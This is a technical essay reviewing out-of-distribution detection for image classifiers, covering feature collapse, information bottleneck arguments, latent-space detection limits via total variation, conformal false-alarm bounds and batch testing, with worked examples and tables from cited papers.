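The last two rows are the best evidence that the objective matters. The architecture, the initial weights, the size of z and the score are all the same. Fine-tuning on one domain's labels raised the false alarms for other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% and lowered those for withheld classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. Size was no protection either: DINOv2's latent vector has 384 numbers and ResNet-50's has 2,048, yet the frozen 384 were far better at exposing pictures from other domains. (That comparison is less clean, since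 ResNet-50 also received smaller images and started from different training data.)

In the same results, the collapse was not total. On colon tissue, the Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned DINOv2 produced only 0.3% false alarms against other domains, so the latent vectors still separated colon tissue from those domains almost completely. The score often mattered more than the encoder. For the ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, the energy score gave 70.7% false alarms and the neighbour distance gave 13.2%. The paper's most prominent figure, 53%, is the softmax average for colon tissue over all eight outside datasets, although the paper presents it as the result for handwritten digits against medical images. For the digits alone, the figure was 38.2%.

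Their remedy is a domain filter that runs before the usual detector. It uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder to measure the distance from an image's vector to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images' vectors, and flags the image if that distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images. Adding the filter to the neighbour score on ResNet-50 cut the false-alarm rate for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the rate for withheld classes unchanged at about 64%. The filter worked poorly on the rocks dataset, whose pictures range from close-ups to whole landscapes and include a marble countertop. Such outliers raised the threshold so much that the false-alarm rate stayed at 52.5%. Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 98% of the training images reduced it to 27.9%.

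DINOv2 might succeed because its training data included similar images. To test this, Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, and they consider both these and colon tissue images new to DINOv2. The frozen network separated the two with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Training without labels

Frozen DINOv2 did worse than the fine-tuned networks on withheld classes, and there is a theory for this too. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) considers encoders that learn from a substitute task, such as recognising how far a picture has been rotated. Suppose the image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the substitute task depends only on x₁. An encoder that solves the task and minimises the bottleneck objective then has I(x₂; z) = 0. If the class labels depend only on x₂, the latent vector contains no information about them, which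 the paper calls label blindness.

The second step is to select images of the familiar classes by a label that depends on x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent, this selection does not change the distribution of x₁, so the encoder has no more reason to record x₂ than before. The paper concludes that detection of the remaining classes is guaranteed to fail.

The single-domain theorem can be vacuous, but this one isn't, because x₂ varies among the training images. An encoder that gives smiling and frowning faces the same latent vector has lost the difference between them. But the last step of the guarantee has the same gap as before. The objective constrains z only on the training images, so an encoder could in principle give every face with an unseen expression its own vector without changing its loss. An encoder that has learned to disregard the differences among all the other expressions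 is unlikely to do this, so the theorem is a good reason to expect failure, but it doesn't guarantee it.

Yang, Yu and Desell designed a test, Adjacent OOD detection, to look for label blindness. It withholds a random quarter of a dataset's classes, and the detector has to flag images from those classes. The familiar and unfamiliar images can therefore be alike in everything but class. They used datasets of seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes, with three random splits of each. The supervised baseline was the softmax score. The methods without labels included SimCLR, which learns to match two altered copies of an image, and the rotation task, both with distance-based scores. The figures are AUROCs.

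| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, softmax | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SimCLR, neighbour | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Rotation task, neighbour | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Rotation task, Mahalanobis | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Most of the results without labels are close to chance, and even the networks trained with labels were poor detectors. The same kind of SimCLR encoder with the neighbour score reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.998 on the easier task of separating faces, cars or food from CIFAR-10 pictures. A benchmark that takes its OOD images from another dataset would therefore not have revealed this weakness.

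The problem is milder when the substitute task depends on the same features as the labels. On CIFAR-10, whose classes look very different, SimCLR reached 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the labelled network. The paper also tested CLIPN, a variant of CLIP that compares images with class names and needs no training on the familiar images. Its best scoring rule beat the labelled baseline on cars (0.81) and food (0.85), but no rule exceeded 0.59 on faces. Captions in CLIPN's training data often name the car model or dish in the picture, whereas a caption with the word "angry" may accompany a picture of a fist.

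### Do ordinary networks reach the optimum?

Both bottleneck theorems assume that training finds the minimum of an objective that ordinary classifiers do not use. The usual cross-entropy loss is low when the correct class has a high probability, and it has no term that penalises I(x; z). Weight decay and the random order of the images may favour simpler encoders, but neither measures I(x; z). *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that large networks may not reach the minimum, but claims that some compression always occurs. That isn't guaranteed, because z loses no information if every image still has its own latent vector, however close the vectors are.

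For example, an encoder that computes z = x_y + 0.001x_d, with both features equal to 0 or 1, keeps both bits, but x_d contributes only a millionth as much variance as x_y. x_d would therefore barely affect a detector that measures ordinary distances, even though it can be recovered exactly from the third decimal place of z.

Trained classifiers show a geometry similar to the bottleneck optimum, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 as neural collapse. Late in training, the latent vectors of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means become equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. With C classes, the means span only C − 1 directions, and the rows of the weight matrix W line up with the means. An encoder with six classes and a 2,048-dimensional latent space would then use only five directions.

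*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures how far single-domain networks go towards this state by their effective rank. If λ̂ᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \ln \hat\lambda_i\Big).$$

The value of r is 4 when four directions have equal shares, and about 1.2 when their shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The table combines its measurements on ResNet-50 with the neighbour score's false alarms for other domains, which come from *Domain Feature Collapse*. That paper used the same training recipe.

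| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 99.7% | 13.2% |
| Fashion | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 98.4% | 14.9% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 99.3% | 31.3% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 78.9% | 31.6% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 90.0% | 33.3% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 84.8% | 33.7% |
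| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 66.5% | 61.8% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.9% | 62.7% |

Six of the eight networks have an effective rank close to their number of classes, so by this measure they are fairly near neural collapse. None reaches it exactly, and in the yoga, garbage and rock networks most of the variance is within the classes.

The paper attributes missed OOD images to this low rank, but its own results don't support that in any simple way. Colon tissue had the fewest false alarms, even though it showed the most complete collapse as measured by the share of variance within classes. Rocks had nearly the most false alarms, despite having by far the highest rank. Accuracy tracks false alarms better, since the two datasets with the worst detection are also the two that the network classifies least accurately. This is only suggestive, because there are just eight datasets and they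 differ in many other ways.

### Small differences are not undetectable

For its theoretical argument, *Beyond the Class Subspace* splits each latent vector into a part within the class directions and a residual. If ID and OOD vectors are similar within the class directions and both have small residuals, their neighbour scores must also be similar. The paper states a bound of ε + 4τ² on the average gap between the two score distributions, where ε is the difference within the class directions and τ² limits the average squared length of the residual.

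This bound is too tight. Suppose every familiar vector lies exactly on its class mean, and every OOD vector lies 0.1 away from a class mean in a residual direction. Then ε = 0 and τ² = 0.01, so under the bound the scores should differ by at most 0.04. They differ by 0.1, because the neighbour distance is 0 for every familiar image and 0.1 for every OOD image. The proof derives an error term of order τ, which the theorem then replaces with τ².

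Detection in this case is perfect, since any threshold between 0 and 0.1 separates the two groups. A small gap between scores hurts detection only if the familiar scores vary by more than the gap. The paper's measurements suggest that a usable gap often exists. In 38 of 40 training runs, the OOD vectors had longer residuals on average than the familiar ones.

In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to exploit such residuals. In their WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet, the class-related principal directions held 28 times as much variance as the rest after training on CIFAR-10, and 490 times as much on CIFAR-100. Suppose familiar vectors typically deviate by 1 along the principal directions and by 0.01 along the others, while an OOD vector also deviates by 1 along the principal directions but by 0.1 along the others. The OOD vector's total deviation is √(1²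 + 0.1²), or about 1.005, which looks normal, but its residual, the part outside the principal directions, is ten times the usual length.

Their method, D-KNN, therefore measures the two parts separately. It scales z to length one, projects it onto the principal directions and onto the remainder, and computes a neighbour distance for each. It then standardises each distance using its mean and standard deviation over the familiar images, and averages the two. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, this cut the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate from 31.3% to 2.3% and raised the AUROC from 0.954 to 0.993.

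D-KNN still uses only the latent vector z, taken from the same network. The information about the digits was therefore already in z, but the ordinary neighbour distance did not capture it. The energy score, by contrast, already had a false positive rate of 0.01% on these digits.

The gains were uneven elsewhere. With a DenseNet, another common architecture, the plain neighbour distance was already at 1.6% on the digits, and D-KNN raised this to 5.5%. For a network trained on ImageNet, the average over seven OOD datasets fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and the figures for textures and one set of deliberately hard images got worse. On images with Gaussian noise, the AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.949. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 0.797, but that is the AUROC of the softmax score.

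Peng and colleagues also prove that their detector's risk goes to zero as neural collapse becomes complete. If the familiar scores have standard deviation σ and the average OOD score is at least Δ higher than their average, a threshold halfway between the two averages has a false-alarm rate of at most 4σ²/Δ². With σ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1 that is 4%, and it goes to zero with σ. But the proof assumes that the gap Δ remains as the familiar vectors contract, which neural collapse does not ensure. An encoder that also contracted the OOD vectors onto the same class means would have no gap left. The proof also bounds only the false-alarm rate, not the share of OOD images that fall below the threshold.

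### Teaching the encoder to keep more

Rescaling z cannot help where training has removed a difference altogether. *Beyond the Class Subspace* therefore changes the training objective. In its teacher-guided training, a frozen DINOv2 serves as the teacher. For each training image, the method removes from the teacher's latent vector the directions that separate the class means. The network in training, the student, must predict what remains from its own z, in addition to the class. The total loss is

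$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \cos\theta\bigr),$$

where θ is the angle between the prediction and the teacher's remainder, and λ = 1 in the main experiments. The student can no longer reduce z to the class without paying for it. Afterwards the designer discards the teacher and the extra prediction layers, so the detector costs no more to run.

Over the eight datasets in the table of ranks, ResNet-50's false alarms at 95% detection changed as follows.

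| Score | Other domains, before | Other domains, after | Withheld classes, before | Withheld classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, the teacher had 1.1% for other domains, so the student closed a little under half of the gap. The teacher was worse than the student for withheld classes, at 81.2%. The student's accuracy rose on five datasets, most on rocks, by 7.7 percentage points, and fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. Its effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets (from 4.5 to 47 on yoga poses, for example) and fell from 79 to 65 on garbage.

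Supervised contrastive training, another change of objective, pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It gave a ResNet-50 more false alarms for other domains than ordinary training did (32.0% with the Mahalanobis distance and 44.4% with the neighbour distance).

When the student was also a DINOv2, the gains in detecting images from other domains were smaller and depended on the score. False alarms fell from 47.7% to 38.9% with the energy score and from 52.5% to 44.4% with the softmax score, but only from 22.3% to 21.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. The paper attributes the smaller gains to the student starting from the teacher's own weights, which leaves it less to learn from the teacher. Even the lowest of these rates is far above the frozen teacher's 1.1%, so keeping a frozen copy for a second detector, as the domain filter does, may be simpler where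 there is enough compute to run two networks. Neither approach solves the problem of detecting new classes within the familiar domain. The best combination in these experiments, a DINOv2 student with a score that combines the logits and the residual, still flagged 59% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

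## Can a detector that sees only the latent vector carry a guarantee?

The experiments above measured the false-alarm rates of particular scores, and a better function of z might have had lower rates. But even if the designer knows P and Q exactly, there is a limit to how well any function of z can distinguish ID from OOD images. This limit depends only on how the encoder distributes their latent vectors.

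### A ceiling for every score

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if some event has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. For images, an event A is a set of images, such as all those with a dark sky.

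Let P_z and Q_z be the distributions of latent vectors that P and Q produce. A set of latent vectors is exactly as probable as the set of all images that the encoder maps into it, so every event about latent vectors is also an event about images. The reverse is false. The preimage set of a latent vector z is the set of all images that the encoder maps to z, and an event that includes only some of these images has no counterpart in the latent space. The latent distance is therefore a maximum over fewer events:

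$$\text{TV}(P_z,Q_z)\le\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which no processing of the data, random or deterministic, makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

How much an encoder loses depends on which images it merges. Suppose there are only four images.

| Image | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
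| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The event "image 2 or 4" has probability 0.3 under P and 0.7 under Q, and no event has a larger difference, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.4. Three encoders each reduce the four images to two latent vectors.

| Images that share a latent vector | P_z | Q_z | TV | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full image) | – | – | 0.4 | 0.75 |
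| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three compress equally, but the last one makes detection impossible.

TV translates directly into errors. A latent-only detector with a fixed threshold flags some set B of latent vectors. Its false-alarm rate is P_z(B) and its miss rate is 1 − Q_z(B), so the two add up to

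$$1-\big[Q_z(B)-P_z(B)\big]\;\ge\;1-\text{TV}(P_z,Q_z).$$

A detector reaches this minimum by flagging every z that is more probable under Q_z than under P_z. In the second row of the table, such a detector flags images 2 and 4, with 30% false alarms and 30% misses.

It follows that the detection rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate plus TV. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this fact to study detectors of machine-written text, and credit Sadasivan and colleagues with the bound on the AUROC that follows from it. If α is the false-alarm rate and TV now stands for the latent distance, the area under the curve is at most

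$$\int_0^1 \min(\alpha+\text{TV},\,1)\,d\alpha \;=\; \tfrac12+\text{TV}-\tfrac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

The best detector attains this bound only in some cases, although Chakraborty and colleagues state that it always does. The two uniform distributions in the first section, on 0 to 2 and on 1 to 3, have a TV of 0.5, and their ceiling of 0.875 equals the bound. In general, however, the best detector reaches the smallest error sum at only one threshold and has a larger sum at others, so its AUROC is below the bound. For the full images in the table, the bound is 0.82, but the best AUROC is 0.75.

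The best detector's ROC curve is concave and passes through a point TV above the diagonal, so the area under it is also at least 1/2 + TV/2. If the latent TV is 0.1, the best AUROC is therefore between 0.55 and 0.595.

TV is hard to compute for high-dimensional distributions. The overlap ρ = ∫√(pq), where p and q are the two densities, is often easier to compute. Since TV is at most √(1 − ρ²), this expression can replace TV in the formula. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) credits the resulting bound to Shapiro and adds a simpler one, 1 − ρ⁴/6, which is slightly lower when ρ is below 0.65.

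### Two Gaussians

Suppose an ID image consists of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and that OOD images have the same distribution shifted by 4 along the second axis. The ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=e^{4x_2-8},$$

so the best detector uses only x₂, whose means are 4 standard deviations apart. For two Gaussians with the same spread and means δ standard deviations apart,

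$$\text{TV}=2\Phi(\delta/2)-1,\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. The table compares four choices of z.

| z | δ | TV | Best AUROC | Ceiling from TV | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 99% |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2.83 | 0.84 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 88% |
| x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 11% |
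| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

In the third row, the OOD shift is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, while the ID values of z have a standard deviation of √1.01, or about 1.005. The best single threshold is halfway between the means, at 0.2, and gives a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 42% each. z still depends on x₂, but the detector can't recover x₂ because x₁ is unknown. In the previous section's encoder, x_y + 0.001x_d, by contrast, the small term could be read off exactly because x_y was either 0 or 1. Rescaling z doesn't help here because it enlarges the variation in x₁ and the shift by the same factor.

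Keeping only x₂ would also halve the size of the image, but would cost nothing against this Q.

### Blind spots of a single score

So far, Q was fixed and the designer could choose the score. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead fix a score φ(x), which may use perfect knowledge of P, and look for a Q that the score cannot distinguish from P. Their Proposition 1 states that such a Q exists whenever an image drawn from P has a nonzero chance of sharing its score with a different ID image. Against this Q, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

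The proof builds Q in two steps. The first step draws a score with the same frequencies as under P. The second draws an image from those with that score, after multiplying the probabilities of some of them by a factor below one and rescaling. For example, suppose that images 1 and 2 in the table of four have the same score. Halving the probability of image 1 and rescaling changes the two probabilities from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.33 and 0.17. Every score is as common under Q as under P, but the distribution of images is different.

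Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian and its own log-density as the score. That density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the score cannot detect any Q that has the same distribution of distances. One example flips the sign of x₂ whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, so all points end up in two of the four quadrants. Another, called R, moves each point along a circle around the origin until it lies on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The log-density has an AUROC of 0.5 against both, but checking whether the signs agree would give an AUROC of 0.75 against the first, and checking whether x₁ equals x₂ would detect R perfectly.

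Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the proof to two different OOD distributions that have the same scores as P and as each other, so the score cannot reveal the type of OOD image either. They attribute this limit to the use of a single number and propose a vector of several statistics instead. More statistics can shrink the blind spot, but the proof does not require φ to be a single number. It also holds when φ is a vector of 512 numbers, provided that different ID images share a vector.

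Zhang and colleagues prove that if Q gives positive probability to the support of P, no detector is free of errors (Proposition 2). The idea of the proof is that a perfect detector would have to accept every image that P can produce and flag every image that Q can produce, but it can't both accept and flag an image that P and Q can each produce.

As stated, the condition is slightly too weak, and their own R is a counterexample. The Gaussian's support is the whole plane, so it contains R, but the test x₁ = x₂ makes no errors because the Gaussian gives the diagonal line probability zero. The proposition does hold if overlap means a region of non-zero measure, as Fang and colleagues define it. It also holds for digital images, since there are finitely many of them and each has its own probability. In all cases, perfect detection is possible exactly when TV is 1. 1 − TV also measures how large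 the error must be, which the proposition leaves open. An overlap of one part in a million, for example, makes perfect detection impossible but has little practical effect.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that common image datasets overlap at all. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples, although they admit that this assumption is untestable. But their latent vectors may still overlap, and then the proposition applies to P_z and Q_z. (Even disjoint supports do not ensure that a detector can be learned from ID images, as Garov and Chaudhuri show.)

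### One distribution that defeats every latent-only detector

Proposition 1 alone is a weak argument against latent vectors, because scores computed from the full image usually have blind spots too. The two kinds of score differ once the designer is allowed to change the score in response to Q.

If a distribution Q differs from the training distribution P, some set of images A is more probable under Q than under P. A detector that sees the full image can flag A, which gives it a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. Such a set exists for every Q, but it depends on Q, and no single detector works for all of them.

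A single distribution Q may defeat every detector that sees only the latent vector. Suppose Q first draws a latent vector z from P_z, then draws an image from those the encoder maps to z, with different frequencies from those of P. The latent distributions of P and Q are identical, so their TV is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5 for every function of z. This includes the softmax probability, the energy, the Mahalanobis distance, the neighbour distance and any future score computed from z. Such a Q exists for every encoder that, with non-zero probability, maps different ID images to the same latent vector.

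Suppose a hospital finds that its detector misses the images from a new scanner. If the detector uses the full image, the hospital can collect the missed images and train a new detector that catches at least some of them. If the detector uses only the latent vector z, and the new scanner leaves the distribution of z unchanged, no number of labelled examples will help. The hospital has to replace the encoder or give the detector the full image.

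Detection is also limited when the latent distributions are close but not identical. If the total variation distance between them is 0.01, every detector that sees only the latent vector has a detection rate at most one percentage point above its false-alarm rate.

### Are these images really unfamiliar?

One objection is that such a Q may contain nothing that a detector should flag. Zhang and colleagues give Q the same support as P to simplify the proof of Proposition 1, so P could also have produced any image drawn from Q.

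For example, suppose that half the dogs in the training photographs face left and half face right, and that the encoder gives a photograph and its mirror image the same latent vector. If all the dogs in Q face left, Q has the same latent distribution as P, so no detector that sees only latent vectors can tell them apart. But each photograph in Q is an ordinary picture of a dog, and flagging it would be a mistake. A change in frequencies can matter, as when a hospital begins to treat older patients, but a single image gives little evidence of such a change, and a batch of images gives more.

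The objection fails if ID latent vectors also have preimages outside the support of P. If nearly every ID latent vector has such a preimage, we can construct Q by drawing z from P_z and then choosing only non-ID images that encode to z. P and Q then have disjoint supports in image space but identical latent distributions.

The three-number pixels from the second section give an example. The encoder computes (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃), and familiar pixels have x₃ = 0.5. Suppose their first two values lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 from x₁ and x₂ and adding 0.1 to x₃ gives a valid pixel with the same latent vector but x₃ = 0.6. If Q consists of these altered pixels, a detector that reads x₃ makes no errors, but every latent-only detector has an AUROC of 0.5.

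If only a share s of ID images have a non-ID partner with the same latent vector, Q can consist of those partners alone, in the same proportions. The best latent-only score then checks whether z has a non-ID partner. It ranks all OOD images above the ID images without a partner and ties with the rest, which gives an AUROC of

$$(1-s)+\frac{s}{2}=1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

With s = 0.9 this is 0.55, and with s = 0.1 it is 0.95.

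For ResNet-18, s is probably close to one if natural images lie on a thin surface (see the second section). But the partner images may only be ordinary photographs with faint added noise. The important question is whether the preimage sets also contain images that a person would call unfamiliar.

Liang and colleagues provide the best evidence that out-of-distribution images can have at least nearly the same latent vectors as in-distribution ones. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for images that resembled a chest X-ray, a lung scan or random noise but had nearly the same latent vector as the photograph. In most cases, the average difference between the two vectors was less than 0.1% of the largest entry. The search succeeded for both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.50 on the noise images and between 0.63 and 0.65 on the medical ones.

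The match was not exact. Solving the ceiling formula for TV gives

$$\text{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})},$$

so an AUROC of 0.65 means that the latent distributions were at least 0.16 apart, up to sampling error. A score that is sensitive to tiny deviations might have separated them better. Still, the result makes a worst-case guarantee for common latent scores implausible, and certificates against such images have to use the image itself. It says much less about ordinary X-rays, since Liang and colleagues had to search for these images and note that an unaltered OOD image usually has a different latent vector.

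### False alarms can be bounded

One guarantee survives for every encoder and every score, and it concerns ID images only. The designer sets aside n ID images that played no part in training the encoder or the score, and computes their scores. A new image with latent vector z then receives the conformal p-value

$$\hat u(z)=\frac{1+\#\{i: d(z_i)\ge d(z)\}}{n+1},$$

where z₁, …, z_n are the latent vectors of these calibration images. The detector flags the new image if this value is at most α.

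With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, the detector flags a new image if its score is among the top 50 when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. If the new image is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The result holds whatever the shape of P or the quality of d, provided the images are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration images and the new ID image could swap places without changing their joint distribution.

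The guarantee holds even for a useless score. If d(z) is a random number, the detector flags 5% of ID images and 5% of OOD images. If d(z) is constant, all images tie and the detector never flags anything, which also satisfies the bound. If the encoder has merged ID and OOD images, even a sensible score has a detection rate of at most 5%, and its false-alarm rate is still at most 5%.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, while a designer usually has only one. With 999 calibration images and no ties, the rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the designer would have to flag only images in the top 39 ranks instead of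 the top 50. The paper also derives a stricter version that holds for all thresholds at once but detects fewer outliers.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't ensure that most flags are correct, because OOD images may be rare. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many cases together, can limit the average share of flags that are false. It sorts the p-values of m test images from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k images.

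Suppose m = 10,000, 100 of the images are OOD, and the designer tolerates 10% false flags. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 images. If all 100 OOD images score higher than every calibration image, the procedure flags them along with about ten ID images. If only 50 do and the other 50 score like ID images, it will usually flag nothing, though the limit on false flags holds in both cases.

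Exchangeability often fails in practice. Calibration images that the network has already seen in training tend to look more typical than new ID images, which makes the threshold too low. Successive inputs may also depend on each other. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) addresses this dependence for a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions as latent states. It calibrates on the highest OOD score from each recorded run of the robot rather than on individual states. This bounds the probability that the score ever exceeds the threshold during a new run of the same kind. There is no matching bound for OOD states, because the designer has only ID states to calibrate on.

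Even when the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, the rate can also differ widely between kinds of ID images. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studies networks that draw boxes around objects, where the typical score depends on box size. In its toy example, ID scores average 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, OOD scores average 2 higher at each size, and all have a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold for both sizes produces all its false alarms on small boxes and misses every unknown object in a large box, with an AUROC of 0.71. Ranking each box only among ID boxes of its own size raises the AUROC to 0.92 and gives both sizes the same false-alarm rate.

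Calibration can therefore improve detection, but only by using information that the score ignored, here the size of the box. The ceiling still holds, because a detector that sees the size as well as the latent vector has a higher one. Lee and colleagues also find that their distance score separates unknown objects best on the last layer before those that serve only the known classes. Detection worsens quickly in later layers, although the bound on false alarms is the same for every layer. If the reference scores are not exchangeable with new ones, they show that the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most the largest gap, in the suspicious tail, between the share of new ID scores and the share of reference scores beyond the same threshold.

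### Detection can be promised against a named Q

A promise about detection needs a specific Q whose latent distribution differs from that of P. If the designer knows both latent densities, the best score is their ratio:

$$d(z)=\frac{q_z(z)}{p_z(z)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, no score computed from z detects more of Q at the same false-alarm rate than the likelihood ratio of Q_z to P_z. If P_z and Q_z differ at all, the ratio's detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate for every false-alarm rate between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random where necessary). The detection rate may still be low. In the Gaussian example with z = x₁ + 0.1x₂, it is 11% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

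A guarantee for one OOD distribution Q doesn't carry over to another. With the full Gaussian input, the best score against an upward shift of 4 is x₂, which detects 99% of OOD images at 5% false alarms but almost none after a downward shift of 4. The score |x₂| detects 98% for either shift. The distance from the origin also covers sideways shifts and detects 96%.

This protection reduces detection only a little in two dimensions, but a lot in many. If the input had another 510 independent Gaussian numbers with the same distribution for ID and OOD images, the distance from the origin would detect only about 13% of OOD images, because the random variation in these numbers would hide the shift. The score x₂ would still detect 99%, but only a designer who knew Q would choose it. Li and colleagues similarly criticize feature-based detectors because only a few latent dimensions help to detect a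 given kind of OOD image, and ID images alone usually don't reveal which ones.

When P and Q overlap, even perfect knowledge of P does not make up for not knowing Q. Zhang and colleagues showed this with Glow, a generative model that assigns a density to every image. They defined P as the distribution of images generated by a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, so they knew the true density. They trained a smaller Glow model on 40,000 of these images for only 50 passes. The true density detected photographs of celebrities' faces with an AUROC of 0.96, while the smaller model's less accurate density reached 0.98. The smaller model's errors happened to lower the density of faces more than that of ID images, which brought its score closer to the ratio.

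In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues specified Q in advance. PixelCNN++, another generative model, gave handwritten digits a higher density than the clothing pictures it was trained on, so its AUROC was 0.097, far worse than chance. When they also trained it to give the digits a low density, the AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-density of new clothing pictures fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. They tested the model on the same kind of digits they had used in training, so the result is evidence only about that Q.

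## How do limits from finite samples differ from limits set by the encoder?

The limits in the previous section apply to a detector that judges one image at a time. A hospital with a new scanner can instead collect a hundred scans and judge them together. This often works much better, because a difference too faint to detect in one scan can become detectable across many. But more scans don't help if the encoder has removed the difference from the latent vectors.

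### A batch of images and two known distributions

Suppose that n independent images all come from P or all come from Q, and that the designer knows both distributions. The batch is then a single draw from one of two larger distributions, Pⁿ and Qⁿ, so the single-image bound applies to it unchanged. The smallest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is

$$1-\text{TV}(P^n,Q^n).$$

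Statisticians call this Le Cam's lemma. (Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* state it for the average of the two error rates, which is half the sum.)

The distance between Pⁿ and Qⁿ is hard to compute directly, but the overlap ρ = ∫√(pq) is easy. The densities of independent images multiply, so the overlap of the two batch distributions is ρⁿ. The lecture notes express this through the Hellinger distance H, where H² = ∫(√p − √q)² = 2(1 − ρ). The smallest error sum is the integral of the lower of the two densities, which never exceeds √(pq). Together with the earlier bound of √(1 − ρ²) on TV, this gives

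$$1-\sqrt{1-\rho^{2n}}\;\le\;1-\text{TV}(P^n,Q^n)\;\le\;\rho^n\;\le\;e^{-nH^2/2}.$$

The overlap is 1 only if the two distributions are identical. If they differ at all, the errors of the best test shrink exponentially as n grows.

In the Gaussian example, OOD images have x₂ shifted by 4, so the ID and OOD means of the leaky encoder's latent z = x₁ + 0.1x₂ are only 0.4 standard deviations apart. The average of n latent values has a standard deviation √n times smaller, so the means of the ID and OOD batch averages are 0.4√n of these smaller standard deviations apart. The AUROC is now the probability that an OOD batch gets a higher OOD score than an ID batch.

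| Images in the batch | AUROC, z = x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Detection at 5% false alarms | AUROC, z = x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 70% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 99% | 0.5 |

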